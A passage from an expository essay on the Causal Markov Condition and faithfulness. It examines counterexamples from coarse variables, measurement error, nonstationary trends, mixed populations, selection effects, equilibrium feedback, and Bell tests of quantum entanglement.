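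The last step assumes that there is a finest level of description. Beckers acknowledges that someone could deny that any such level exists wherever there are causes and effects. He doubts that anyone could argue persuasively for this denial, and thinks a theory of causation should not have to rely on it. Pearl cannot easily deny that a finest level exists, since his defence of the condition starts from a fully detailed microscopic description, where he takes the condition to hold.

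The argument also depends on the example's particular numbers. If Z divided the dial at 50, V could be the position within each half, from 1 to 50. Each combination of Z and V would then correspond to exactly one position, and together they would screen off the displays from each other. The same repair works for a dial that moves smoothly from 0 to 100, wherever one divides it. V can be how far the dial is through the low or high range. If the division is at 40, for example, "low, halfway along" means 20 and "high, halfway along" means 70. Beckers's example therefore refutes the claim that one can *always* restore the condition by adding realistic variables, but not the weaker claim that one usually can.

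A defender could instead say that Z, Y and A are not causally sufficient, because X is a direct cause of both displays and the graph omits it. This raises the same difficulty as the coins. Z is a less detailed description of X, not a separate cause alongside it, and the definition of causal sufficiency does not specify whether omitting detail counts as omitting a cause.

Faithfulness can fail when a graph includes two descriptions of the same quantity. Suppose a graph includes the temperature in Celsius, the temperature in Fahrenheit and a shop's ice cream sales. Sales depend on the temperature, but once we know it in one unit, knowing it in the other tells us nothing more about sales. A faithful graph would have to imply both of these conditional independences, which it could do only by leaving sales unconnected to either temperature. But then it would wrongly imply that sales are independent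 of the temperature.

*Factored space models* (2024) generalizes this point. When some variables are deterministic functions of others, generally no causal graph satisfies both the Markov condition and faithfulness. This matters for data such as images, where the position of an object is a function of the pixels. The paper proposes replacing causal graphs with a framework that represents both probabilistic and deterministic relationships at every level of detail.

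### Measuring a cause with error

A noisy measurement of a common cause fails to screen off the cause's effects from one another, for much the same reason that a coarse description of the cause fails to. Suppose a laboratory tests the food of Reichenbach's theatre troupe, which is tainted one time in ten. It gets the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the food is tainted.

The test is positive with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Half of these positives are correct, so after a positive test the food is as likely to be tainted as not. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if the food is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, so after a positive test each has a 0.45 chance of illness. Both are ill with probability 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.325, but if their illnesses were independent, this would be 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. If the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading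 man is ill rises from 0.45 to 0.72, because her illness is evidence that the positive test was correct.

A more accurate test reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. If the laboratory is right 99% of the time, then after a positive test her illness raises the probability of his from 0.74 to 0.79. Collecting more data does not remove this dependence, because it does not come from sampling error. With enough data, an algorithm that treated the test result as the state of the food would still find the two illnesses dependent, and might connect them with an arrow.

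Unlike Beckers's dial, this case is not a counterexample. The test result and the state of the food are separate, and someone can change one without changing the other, for instance by mislabelling a sample. The condition holds on the correct graph, which has arrows from the food to the test and to each actor's illness. The practical difficulty is that researchers often have only the measurement. In epidemiology, for example, adjusting for the diet that patients report does not adjust for their actual diet.

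### When variables are distinct

The standard reply to the examples of overlap and coarse-graining is that the condition applies only to distinct, well-chosen variables. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines intended it for well-chosen variables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as variables without these defects. Describing Salmon's pool shot in more detail is a reply of the same kind.

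Beckers objects that this reply "is of no practical use whatsoever" without non-circular criteria for when variables are well chosen. If "well chosen" just means that common causes screen off their effects from one another, then the condition is trivially true, because it is restricted to the variables for which it holds. He suggests that philosophers look for non-circular criteria instead of debating whether the condition is universal.

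One criterion comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who tried to analyse causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause. If someone had not written "Lon", they would not have written "London", but writing "Lon" is part of writing "London", not a cause of it. Lewis therefore restricted his theory to distinct events. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not count two events as distinct if one logically entails the other or if one lies within the other in space and time.

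This criterion does not mention probabilities, so it is not circular. It handles the dartboard when region A lies inside region B, but not when the two regions only partly overlap. One could forbid all overlap, but the ban would have to specify which kind. In a diagram where each point is a possible state of the world and area represents probability, the leading lady's illness and the leading man's illness are two regions. Their positive correlation means that these regions overlap more than they would if the illnesses were independent. Banning that kind of overlap would exclude the correlations that the condition is supposed to explain. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet given a precise account of distinctness that is general enough without ruling out too much.

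Another criterion is Beckers's requirement that variables can be set independently, meaning that we can conceive, at least in principle, of an intervention that gives them any combination of values. This rules out the two coin totals, since U = 0 requires coin Y to land tails and W = 2 requires it to land heads. It also rules out pairing phthisis with consumption, or "C and D" with "D or E", because no intervention could produce the first without the second. The criterion is not circular either, because it refers to what someone could do rather than to which variables are independent of each other.

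But variables can pass this test and still violate the condition. The overlapping regions pass because someone can place a dart in region A only, in region B only, in both or in neither. The pendulum's two energies add up to 10 joules only as long as nobody interferes, so they also pass, because a push from outside can add kinetic energy without changing the potential energy. The contents of the factory's two tanks pass for the same reason. The dial example passes because someone could set each display by hand to any number, whether the dial is high or low. The test is therefore a good way to detect variables that overlap in meaning, but it doesn't detect variables that aren't detailed enough.

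### When a variable is detailed enough

A natural criterion for how finely to divide a variable is that one may merge two values of a cause only if they have the same consequences. The forecaster's label "low" fails this test because storms follow 80% of the very low-pressure days and 40% of the other days with that label. If storms followed 60% of both kinds of day, a barometer could still distinguish them, but its reading would not help predict a storm on a day recorded as "low".

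If a detailed variable screens off two effects from each other, a coarser version of it will too, provided that the values it merges together give the same probabilities for at least one of the effects. A researcher can check this one effect at a time, without first asking whether the effects are independent of each other. To that extent, one can define "well chosen" without appealing to the Causal Markov Condition.

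However, this criterion assumes that the detailed description screens off the effects, and only ensures that the coarser one does too. If no description of Cartwright's factory screens off the effects, the criterion cannot supply one that does. A researcher also needs detailed records, or experiments on the detailed variable, to find out whether merging its values is harmless, because the label "low" doesn't show which pressures it covers.

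When a variable fails to screen off its effects from each other, a defender of the Causal Markov Condition can reply that the variable was too coarse. Suppose a forecaster says this about recording pressure only as "low". If the forecaster then measures the exact pressure and finds that it does screen off the effects, they have learned something about the weather. A forecaster who gives the same reply but cannot name a better variable is only protecting the condition from the evidence.

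Many variables outside physics may have no better replacement. Beckers's examples are civil war and inflation, which can be causes even though people have deliberately left their meanings somewhat vague. Suppose that wages and rents remain correlated among countries with the same rate of inflation. An economist could look for another common cause, or could divide inflation into the prices of food, fuel and housing. But the way people use the word "inflation" does not determine which detailed description of an economy it stands for. The economist would have to choose one, and whether the condition holds might depend on that choice.

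## Correlations from trends, mixed populations, selection and equilibrium

Two quantities that both rise over time, as wages and rents tend to, will correlate whether or not anything connects them. The philosopher Elliott Sober used this fact to argue against Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle, and it raises the same problem for the Causal Markov Condition. Misleading correlations can also appear when researchers pool different groups, select their sample by effects of the variables they are studying, or observe a system only after it has reached equilibrium. All these correlations can arise even when the variables are distinct and measured exactly.

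### Venetian sea levels and British bread prices

Sober's example is that the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain have both been rising for centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread. Sober (2001), in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices, and the Principle of the Common Cause*, argues that any two causally independent quantities will correlate if both increase steadily, even if they do so only on average. A short invented series shows the effect:

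| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 20 | 21 | 22 | 25 | 28 |
| Bread price | 10 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
| Rise in sea level since last year | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Rise in bread price since last year | | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The sea level and the bread price are each above their five-year average in years 4 and 5 only. Both are therefore high in 40% of years, whereas independence would require 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Their correlation coefficient is 0.95. But their yearly rises are uncorrelated, since each of the four combinations of a small or large rise occurs once.

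Sober considers three explanations of such a correlation: a hidden common cause, an unrepresentative sample, and a mixture of populations with different causes. He rejects the second because more years of data would show the same pattern. He rules out a common cause by assumption, and concludes that the two quantities rise because of separate causes. One could dispute the assumption, since a changing climate might affect both harvests and seas, but it would be easy to find another pair of rising quantities that avoids this objection.

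### Samples and probabilities

The usual reply is that a correlation in a sample need not be a correlation in probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares sampling to drawing balls from an urn, where the frequency of black balls drawn is a good estimate of their proportion in the urn if the draws are independent. But the sea level in one year is usually close to the previous year's, and its distribution shifts over time. The 40% in the table therefore does not estimate any fixed probability.

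The economist Kevin Hoover replied to Sober in the same way in 2003. He distinguishes associations, which belong to a sample, from correlations, which belong to the probability model behind it, and holds that only correlations reveal anything about the system. Sober's data are nonstationary, meaning that their probabilities change over time. A stationary series has about the same mean in every subsample (Hoover, Juselius and Jøhansen, 2023, *A Graphical Causal-Search Methodology for Cointegrated Systems*), but the average sea level in the table rises from 20.5 in the first two years to 26.5 in the last two.

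If history ran many times over, the sea level and the price of bread in year 5 would differ from one history to another. If nothing connects them, bread would be no more expensive in the histories with unusually high seas. The Causal Markov Condition requires only this of the variables "sea level in year 5" and "bread price in year 5", and the whole table contains just one observation of that pair.

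In *The Common Cause Principle* (1992), Arntzenius finds it plausible that the sea level and the bread price at any later time are independent given both their values at an earlier time. The earlier pair of values then screens off the later values from each other, although nobody would call that pair a common cause. A version of the principle that requires only that something earlier screens off the correlation might therefore be consistent with the example.

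Daniel Steel, also writing in 2003, thought the correlation could be genuine. If someone picks one of the five years at random, the probability that both quantities are high in that year is 0.4. Steel concluded that the example is a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle, and that researchers therefore cannot apply the principle to nonstationary data.

In *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices and the Principle of the Common Cause*, San Pedro agrees with Steel that the correlation is genuine, and points out that the date screens it off. In the table, both quantities are high in every year after year 3 and in no other year. But he can't see how a date could be a cause, so he suggests that the correlation is "purely formal", a product of the way people model the data. Reichenbach wanted to explain improbable coincidences, and it is not improbable that two rising quantities are both high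 towards the end of a period. If purely formal correlations need no causal explanation, Sober has not found a counterexample.

The screening off is less informative than it seems, because in a single history each year has only one sea level and one bread price. The exact year therefore screens off any two series from each other, even if one causes the other. San Pedro also needs a way to recognise purely formal correlations other than by failing to find a cause. Removing the trend from either series is a reasonable test, since a correlation produced only by the trends should then disappear, as it does for the yearly rises in the table.

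Sober acknowledges that a weaker version of the principle, proposed to rescue it, avoids his original example. He argues that this version is also wrong, using the distinction in evolutionary biology between similarities that species inherit from a common ancestor and similarities that evolve separately.

The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a problem for the urn reply. An actor who is ill one night is more likely to be ill the next, and may afterwards be immune, so nights in Reichenbach's theatre troupe are not independent draws either. If a lack of independence disqualifies Sober's data, it may also disqualify many of the examples meant to support the principle.

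But the reply requires only that the data be stationary, and a series can be stationary even if its values depend on earlier ones. If the actors' illnesses last a few days and the restaurants are no worse this year than last, the frequencies settle to fixed probabilities over a long enough tour. The dependence only means that a hundred nights contain less information than a hundred independent draws would. A correlation that comes from trends, however, doesn't go away as the series gets longer. Distinguishing stationary from nonstationary data therefore keeps the theatre troupe example but excludes many of the quantities that economists and climate scientists study, unless they first deal with the trends.

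Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems both with attempts to explain away Sober's example and with the claim that it makes no practical difference. He restates the principle as an explicitly fallible guide to reasoning, which seems right for anyone who starts from data. Sober's example refutes the claim that every lasting correlation in a sample has a causal explanation, but not the Causal Markov Condition for variables defined at particular times, because that condition concerns what would happen across many histories.

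### Mixed populations

Picking a random year from a changing series is like picking a random person from a mixture of different groups. Suppose that a population consists of two groups of equal size. Characteristics A and B are independent within each group, but each has probability 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other. In the whole population, A and B each have probability 0.5, so they would occur together with probability 0.25 if they were independent. They actually do so with probability

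0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

The excess of 0.16 is the product of the two groups' shares of the population and the differences between the groups in how common A and B are: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8. It is zero if either characteristic is equally common in both groups. This is a simple case of the "mixing theorem", which Steel used to show that the correlation in Sober's example can be genuine. The theorem also explains why removing the trend from one of two series is enough to remove the correlation that the trends produce.

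Group membership screens off A from B, so the condition holds if membership is a common cause of both. It is a common cause if moving someone from one group to the other would change the chance of each. Suppose the groups are the pupils of two schools, A is being able to swim and B is being able to play the violin. One school has a pool and a violin teacher, and the other has neither. Sending a child to the better-equipped school would raise the chance of each skill, so the school is a common cause. A graph that omits it is not causally sufficient, so the correlation is not a counterexample.

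Suppose that a researcher combines a hospital's records from 1925 and 2025. The later patients are much more likely to own a telephone and to have taken antibiotics, so the two are correlated in the combined records. Nobody can move a patient from 1925 to 2025, and it is hard to say what such an intervention would involve. Telephones and antibiotics might have spread for entirely separate reasons rather than through a common cause such as a century of economic growth. In that case, the year is a label for two sets of circumstances and not a cause of either.

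The pooled records then violate the screening-off rule if they are treated as a single population. A defender of the condition can reply that it applies only to populations whose members are all subject to the same probabilities. This restricts the condition, but not arbitrarily, because the researcher can usually find out where the records came from without first checking whether A and B are independent. Alternatively, the researcher can add the year to the graph as a label, much as Dawid adds a variable to record whether anyone is intervening. The label screens off the correlation without anyone having to claim that it is a cause.

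A researcher who combines two groups also has a sample of only two groups. Any two characteristics that differ between 1925 and 2025 will correlate in the combined records. If the researcher could draw on a thousand separate societies, in which telephones and antibiotics had spread independently, the correlation would nearly vanish. Sober's example has the same weakness because all the years it covers, however many, belong to one history.

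Mixing populations therefore limits the scope of the condition if group membership is not a cause; otherwise it leaves the scope intact but can still mislead researchers. In practice, the danger is greatest when nobody has recorded each person's group.

### Selecting a sample by its effects

Forré and Mooij (2025), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality*, plot countries' chocolate consumption against Nobel laureates per head and find a correlation of 0.69. Wealth is a plausible common cause, since rich countries can afford both chocolate and science. But Forré and Mooij list several other possible explanations. One is that the two quantities are independent, but whoever made the plot included only countries close to a diagonal line.

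To see how selection creates a correlation, imagine a town of 1,000 people where diseases A and B each affect 100 people, independently of each other. Ten people then have both diseases, 90 have only A, 90 only B, and 810 neither. The town's hospital admits everyone with at least one of the diseases.

| | Have disease A | Of these, also have B | Do not have disease A | Of these, have B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
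| Whole town | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Hospital | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 | 90 (100%) |

In the town, having disease A makes no difference to the chance of having B. In the hospital, every patient without A has B, because otherwise they would not be there. A doctor who studied only these patients might conclude that A protects against B.

This effect is known as Berkson's paradox. *As Time Goes By*, a paper on Reichenbach's theory of time, traces it to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1918 and argues that Reichenbach rediscovered it independently. Correlations that come from conditioning on a common effect threatened Reichenbach's attempt to define the direction of time, so he added a "No Fatalism Principle", which forbids explaining an association between events by their effects.

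The Causal Markov Condition gives the right answer here without any addition. The doctor looked only at patients and so unknowingly conditioned on hospital admission, which is a collider with arrows from both diseases. The condition requires A and B to be independent in the town but allows them to be dependent among patients.

However, this reply requires a restriction that causal sufficiency does not supply. Suppose the doctor draws a graph with only A and B and, correctly, no arrow between them. The graph omits no common cause, because admission is a common *effect*. Yet A and B are dependent among the patients. To avoid counting this as a counterexample, we have to require that the probabilities be those the causes produce before anyone discards cases because of what happened later. This requirement is fair, since the hospital's admissions policy explains the correlation and the doctor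 can check this explanation by surveying the town.

Selection is harder to check for when natural processes cause it. Palaeontologists have only the bones that survived, and astronomers see only the objects bright enough to detect. They can't survey the rest, so their models need to represent the selection. The condition still holds for the whole population, but a researcher who leaves the selection out will draw arrows between unrelated causes.

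### A bathtub at equilibrium

Feedback creates a problem even when the data have no trends and come from a complete sample of a single population. The standard example, which Iwasaki and Simon discussed in 1994, is a bathtub with the tap running and the plug out. Deeper water exerts more pressure, which pushes water out faster, and a faster outflow lowers the water. The depth therefore changes until the outflow equals the inflow.

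Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, consider a large collection of such tubs, with different taps and drains, after the water in each has settled. At that point:

- the outflow equals the inflow from the tap
- the pressure is whatever it takes to push that outflow through the drain
- the depth is whatever it takes to produce that pressure.

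Each line determines one quantity from those already known, apart from some independent variation between tubs. The graph that gives the independences is therefore tap → outflow → pressure → depth, with another arrow from drain to pressure. For example, the size of the drain is independent of the outflow, and independent of the depth given the pressure. Dash simulated such tubs in 2005, and the PC algorithm recovered this graph from the results.

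But if we read the arrows as causes, the graph gives wrong predictions. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, imagine putting the tub outside in the rain. The rain adds water without changing the flow from the tap, so we would naturally represent it as an intervention on the depth. No arrows leave the depth, so the graph implies that nothing else will change. In fact, the outflow has to increase until it matches the tap and the rain together, which requires a higher pressure.

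This example uses invented figures to show the effects of different interventions. The tap supplies 6 units of water a minute, the outflow equals the drain size times the pressure, and the pressure equals gravity times the depth. The drain size is 2 and gravity is 1, except where the table gives other values.

| Once the water has settled | Outflow | Pressure | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 6 | 3 | 3 |
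| Someone widens the drain to 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Rain adds 2 units a minute | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Someone moves the tub to where gravity is half as strong | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Someone uses a hose to hold the depth at 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Weaker gravity changes only the depth, as the independence graph implies. The hose changes the pressure and outflow as well as the depth. So the effect of changing the depth depends on whether the intervention alters the relation between depth and pressure or the balance between water coming in and going out.

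Blom and colleagues therefore use two graphs. Their "Markov ordering graph" is the one above, which gives the independences. Their "causal ordering graph" also has a node for each equation, placed with the variable that the equation determines at equilibrium. They construct it with an algorithm that Herbert Simon introduced in 1953. The law for how the *depth* changes becomes the rule that inflow equals outflow, so the algorithm places it with the *outflow*. Rain alters this law, and following the arrows from there leads to the outflow, the pressure and the depth, which are exactly the quantities that change. Gravity appears in the equation that determines the depth, and no arrows lead on from there. Iwasaki and Simon had called the graph without equations "the causal graph", which Blom and colleagues consider a misnomer.

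If the drain is widened, more water runs out at first, but the level then falls until the outflow is back at 6. Blom and Mooij call this perfect adaptation. The effects of the wider drain and the lower level cancel exactly, whatever the size of the tap or drain, because feedback changes the level until outflow equals inflow. Pearl's reason for expecting faithfulness to hold, that exact cancellation needs precise tuning, therefore does not apply here.

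The same thing can happen in biology. In a simple model of a viral infection, the immune response grows when the number of infected cells is above a threshold and shrinks when it is below, so the system can settle only at the threshold. Blom and Mooij changed the rate at which the body produces cells that the virus can infect, and each time the number of infected cells changed and then returned to its original value.

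Blom and Mooij also simulated a chain of proteins that carries signals inside cells. An outside signal activates RAS, which activates RAF, then MEK, then ERK, and ERK inhibits the start of the chain. They chose settings at which the rates of activating and deactivating ERK hardly depended on how much ERK was already active. Over 500 runs, the signal had a correlation of 0.03 or less with each of the first three proteins, but 0.78 with ERK, the furthest from it. In another simulation, they varied the rate at which MEK activates ERK and applied a simple causal discovery algorithm to the equilibrium values. Its output had MEK causing RAF and RAF causing RAS, the reverse of the order of activation. Blom and Mooij suggest that feedback of this kind may explain some of the backward arrows that other researchers have found in real protein data, though measurement error could also produce them.

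None of this refutes the Causal Markov Condition. The physical influences in the bathtub form a loop from depth to pressure to outflow and back to depth, and the condition as usually stated covers only graphs without loops. Leaving out the arrow from outflow to depth would remove the loop, but the graph would then imply that the size of the drain is independent of the depth, which is false because tubs with wide drains are shallower. One could instead give each variable a separate node for every moment, so that the depth now affects the pressure a moment later. This graph has no loops, but a researcher who looks only at the settled tubs has omitted the earlier depths and pressures, which are common causes of the final ones.

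Equilibrium therefore limits the scope of the condition, and the limit is easy to overlook. In the bathtub, a loop-free graph fits all the independences, and one cannot tell from the data that its arrows are unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions. Blom and Mooij advise against reading such arrows as direct causes unless one can rule out feedback. Researchers who know the equations can also check whether each variable's rate of change depends on its own current value. If it does, each equation usually remains matched to its own variable at equilibrium, and it is clear what an intervention on that variable means. The depth of the bathwater fails this check because its rate of change depends only on the flows in and out.

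## Bell tests and quantum common causes

In most of the counterexamples so far, a defender of the Causal Markov Condition can suppose that some hidden common cause would screen off the correlation. But in 1964 John Bell proved that no common cause in the past of entangled particles, even a hidden one, could screen off all the correlations that quantum theory predicts for them. Physicists have since observed those correlations many times.

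Two particles are entangled if quantum theory gives a complete description of the pair but not of either particle alone. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". For example, two electrons can be entangled so that each gives "up" half the time, but their results always agree when both are measured vertically or both horizontally.

This agreement alone does not violate the condition, because both particles could leave their source with properties that determine matching results. Compton scattering alone does not violate it either, because a hidden variable could determine how the photon and the electron share their energy. Bell's argument requires measurements along directions that are neither the same nor at right angles.

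### The experiment and its graph

A source sends one particle to each of two distant stations. At each station, a random number generator chooses between two measurement directions. The left station measures along the vertical (setting a = 0) or the horizontal (a = 1). The right station measures along a line tilted 45 degrees from the vertical, either towards the left station's horizontal direction (b = 0) or away from it (b = 1). The results, A on the left and B on the right, are +1 for "up" and −1 for "down".

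If the particles' shared past explains the correlations, the causal graph is

a → A ← λ → B ← b,

where λ stands for everything in the past that affects both results. It can have any number of values, and nobody needs to be able to measure it. There is no arrow from a to B or from b to A, because each station finishes its measurement before light could bring news of the other's setting. The Causal Markov Condition then requires λ to be independent of the settings, and to screen off the results from each other once the settings are given:

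P(A, B | a, b, λ) = P(A | a, λ) × P(B | b, λ).

### Why S cannot exceed 2

Let E(a, b) be the average of A × B for a given pair of settings. It is 1 if the results always match and −1 if they always differ. In 1969 Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt combined the four averages into one number, now called the CHSH quantity:

S = E(0, 0) + E(0, 1) + E(1, 0) − E(1, 1).

The limit on S follows in four steps.

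1. Fix a value of λ. Let A₀ and A₁ be the average left results for the two left settings, and B₀ and B₁ the average right results for the two right settings. All four numbers lie between −1 and 1.
2. Because λ screens off the results from each other, the average of a product is the product of the averages. For this value of λ, the combination is therefore A₀B₀ + A₀B₁ + A₁B₀ − A₁B₁, which equals A₀(B₀ + B₁) + A₁(B₀ − B₁).
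3. This is at most |B₀ + B₁| + |B₀ − B₁|, which is twice the larger of |B₀| and |B₁|. So it is at most 2.
4. Since λ is independent of the settings, all four correlations average over the same mixture of values of λ. S is then an average of numbers that are never above 2, so S is at most 2.

The limit holds even if λ only fixes the probabilities of each particle's results, as long as the two particles' results are independent given λ.

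In quantum theory, each correlation for the entangled state above is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In three of the four pairs, the directions are 45 degrees apart and the correlation is 0.707. In the fourth pair, with both settings at 1, the directions are 135 degrees apart and the correlation is −0.707. S is therefore 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83.

The experiment can also be seen as a game in which two players in separate rooms each receive a random 0 or 1. To win, they must give matching answers, unless both receive a 1, in which case their answers must differ. If the players can only agree on a strategy beforehand, they win at most 75% of the time, which corresponds to S = 2. Sharing entangled particles lets them win about 85% of the time.

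### What the experiments found

Early Bell tests found violations of Bell inequalities but left loopholes. If the stations were too close, a signal could pass between them during a trial. If the detectors missed many particles, the detected pairs might not be typical of all the pairs. For years, experiments closed one of these loopholes or the other, but not both.

Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes. They used single electrons trapped in two diamond chips, in laboratories 1,280 metres apart at Delft University of Technology. Each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and the photons travelled through optical fibre to a third laboratory between them. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the two electrons had become entangled, so the team could count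 every trial that followed this signal.

Light takes 4.27 microseconds to travel between the stations. Choosing a setting and preparing the measurement took at most 0.48 microseconds, and reading the spin took 3.7. The team ran 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42 ± 0.20.

With so few trials, the statistical evidence was modest. The team calculated a p-value of 0.039, allowing for devices that remember earlier trials and for slightly predictable settings. As *Three ways to find comfort with the Bell proof* (2026) explains, this is the probability of a violation at least this large if the results obey Bell's limit. It is not the probability that they obey it. Two other groups also published loophole-free tests in 2015, using photons, and more have followed.

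*Postselection-loophole-free Bell test under strict spacetime constraints* (2026) reports a test with far more data than the Delft test. It found S = 2.583 ± 0.002 from about 1.9 million pairs of detections, collected in less than half an hour. This is more than 265 standard deviations above 2, which makes it better evidence than the Delft result against luck. However, the analysis leaves out trials in which a detector registered nothing, so it assumes that the detected pairs were a fair sample. The Delft test doesn't need this assumption, so it is better evidence against explanations that rely on unusual detectors.

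Physicists have also asked when a measurement ends. If a result becomes definite only some time after the detector responds, a signal might still arrive in time to influence it. *Test of the essential collapse-locality loophole* (2026) describes an experiment that closes one of the two versions of this loophole.

### Ways to explain the violation

Since S exceeds 2, the graph and the Causal Markov Condition cannot both be right. One can add an arrow to the graph or give up screening off.

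One possible arrow runs from the left setting to the right result. This influence would have to travel faster than light, but nobody could use it to send a message, because the frequency of each right result is the same whatever the left setting. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions, includes such influences. Its relativistic versions need a preferred frame of reference that no experiment can detect.

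Alternatively, the settings may depend on the source, an idea known as superdeterminism. An arrow could run from λ to a setting, or the two could share an earlier cause. Experimenters have made such a cause less plausible by changing how they choose the settings. In the Big Bell Test of 30 November 2016, described in *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026), about 100,000 volunteers around the world supplied the choices.

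No experiment can exclude superdeterminism, since everything may share a cause in the very early universe. But someone who accepts it for Bell tests needs a reason not to accept it for randomized trials, where it would allow coin tosses to assign treatment to the patients who were going to recover anyway.

The arrow could also run backwards in time, from the setting to λ, so that the particles leave the source in a state that depends on measurement settings chosen later. On this view, no influence travels faster than light.

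Finally, one can keep the graph and accept that the common cause does not screen off its effects, so the Causal Markov Condition fails in quantum mechanics. *Quantum causal models, faithfulness and retrocausality* (2015) calls this "the usual response". The quantum state of the pair is then a common cause of both results, like the process in Cartwright's factory. Unlike in Cartwright's stipulated example, the correlations have been observed in experiments, and a hidden variable that determined the results would not restore the condition.

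The evidence rests partly on assumptions that experiments cannot check, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Experimenters can check that the distant setting makes no difference to the frequency of a result, but not that it makes no difference *given λ*, or that λ is independent of the settings, because nobody observes λ. The entry also reports that common causes that screen off the results are mathematically possible if each correlation may have its own common cause and these conditions are weak enough. Stronger versions of the conditions rule such causes out. The stronger versions are reasonable, but a defender of the Causal Markov Condition who is willing to accept the consequences can still reject them.

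### Why the extra arrows need fine-tuning

Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, found that all the explanations that add arrows violate faithfulness, because their causal influences must balance exactly to reproduce the observed independences.

An invented model shows how this works for a faster-than-light influence. Suppose λ includes a fair coin toss. The left result is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The coin sets the right result in the same way, except that the sign is reversed when both settings are 1. This strategy wins the game every time, so S is 4. Reversing the right result at random in 14.6% of trials lowers S to 2.83.

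In this model, the left setting affects the right result, but the right result is +1 half the time whatever the left setting is. This holds only because the coin is exactly fair. Suppose the coin came up heads 60% of the time, and ignore the random reversals. When b is 1, the right result would be +1 in 60% of trials if a is 0, but in only 40% if a is 1. After enough trials, someone on the right could work out which setting the person on the left had chosen.

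Wood and Spekkens prove that something like this is unavoidable in any classical causal model without loops. In the observed data, the settings are independent of each other, and each result is independent of the distant setting given the local one. The proof is roughly as follows.

1. These independences imply that the left setting is independent of the right result, and the right setting of the left result. In a faithful graph, neither pair can have an arrow or a hidden common cause between its members, and nor can the two settings.
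2. The only possible connections are therefore between each setting and its own result, and between the two results.
3. An arrow from the left result to the right one would make the left setting correlate with the right result, which it does not. An arrow in the other direction fails for the same reason. So only a hidden common cause can connect the results.
4. The graphs that remain all imply the screening-off equation that leads to Bell's inequality. But the experiments violate that inequality.

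*A sideways look at faithfulness for quantum correlations* (2020) restates this result as an inconsistency among three assumptions: that quantum predictions are correct, that the correlations have a causal explanation in the standard framework, and that faithfulness holds.

The defect is less serious if something explains the balance, but without an explanation, an influence that never shows up in the statistics is hard to believe in. The physicist Antony Valentini suggests that particles in the de Broglie–Bohm theory have settled into an equilibrium in which the faster-than-light influences average out. They would then cancel exactly without specially chosen parameters, just as a bathtub's outflow returns to match the flow from the tap without anyone adjusting the drain. His proposal also implies that a system out of equilibrium could be used to send signals faster than light, but nobody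 has found such a system.

The result also shows a weakness in algorithms that look for causes by testing independences. Correlations that satisfy Bell's inequality, such as those between matching vertical measurements, can have exactly the same independences as correlations that violate it. Wood and Spekkens show that an algorithm that allows for latent variables returns essentially Bell's graph in both cases, though that graph cannot produce the correlations that violate the inequality.

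The algorithm goes wrong because a graph with latent variables can imply constraints other than independences. Suppose that three variables have no arrows between them, and that each pair has its own hidden common cause. This graph implies no independences among the three, but it rules out all three agreeing nearly all the time. An algorithm can detect such constraints only if it uses the strength of the correlations.

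### One event or two

Hausman and Woodward tried to save the Causal Markov Condition by treating the two results as parts of a single event that takes place at both stations, rather than as distinct effects of a common cause. Their reason was that nobody can intervene on one result separately from the other. On this view, the graph needs only one variable for the joint result, so the condition does not require a common cause to screen off one result from the other.

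In *Evidence for interactive common causes* (2021), the philosopher Paul Näger replies that Cartwright concentrated on examples from outside quantum physics, so this redescription had gone largely unchallenged. He argues that all the supposed quantum cases of common causes that fail to screen off their effects involve entanglement. He considers various ways of redescribing these cases, including Hausman and Woodward's, and concludes that none is appropriate if measurement physically collapses the entangled state. On that interpretation, he thinks the best causal model has a common cause that does not screen off its effects.

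The Delft experiment supports Näger's view that the two results are distinct. Separate instruments more than a kilometre apart recorded them, all four combinations of results are possible, and someone could alter one record without touching the other. The results therefore pass the tests of distinctness that philosophers apply to other variables. If we could merge any two variables that remain correlated after conditioning on their causes, the Causal Markov Condition could never fail.

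But Näger's conclusion depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. In the de Broglie–Bohm theory, there is no collapse, and an arrow from one station to the other explains the correlation. So the experiments show that Bell's graph and the Causal Markov Condition cannot both hold. Whether the condition is what fails depends partly on whether one would rather accept fine-tuning or give up screening off.

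### Quantum causal models

Wood and Spekkens suggested that a quantum version of causal models might explain the correlations without fine-tuning. Allen, Spekkens and colleagues developed one. They keep the qualitative part of Reichenbach's principle, that correlated things are causally connected, and change the rule for how a common cause affects the probabilities.

In their models, a node is a place and time at which someone could intervene on a quantum system. Each node has an incoming system, before the intervention, and an outgoing system, after it, much as Richardson and Robins split a treatment into a natural and an imposed half. A quantum channel replaces each probability table, turning any state of the systems leaving a node's parents into a state of the system arriving at the node. Physicists can write the channel as a matrix, ρ(X | C), which takes the place of P(X | C).

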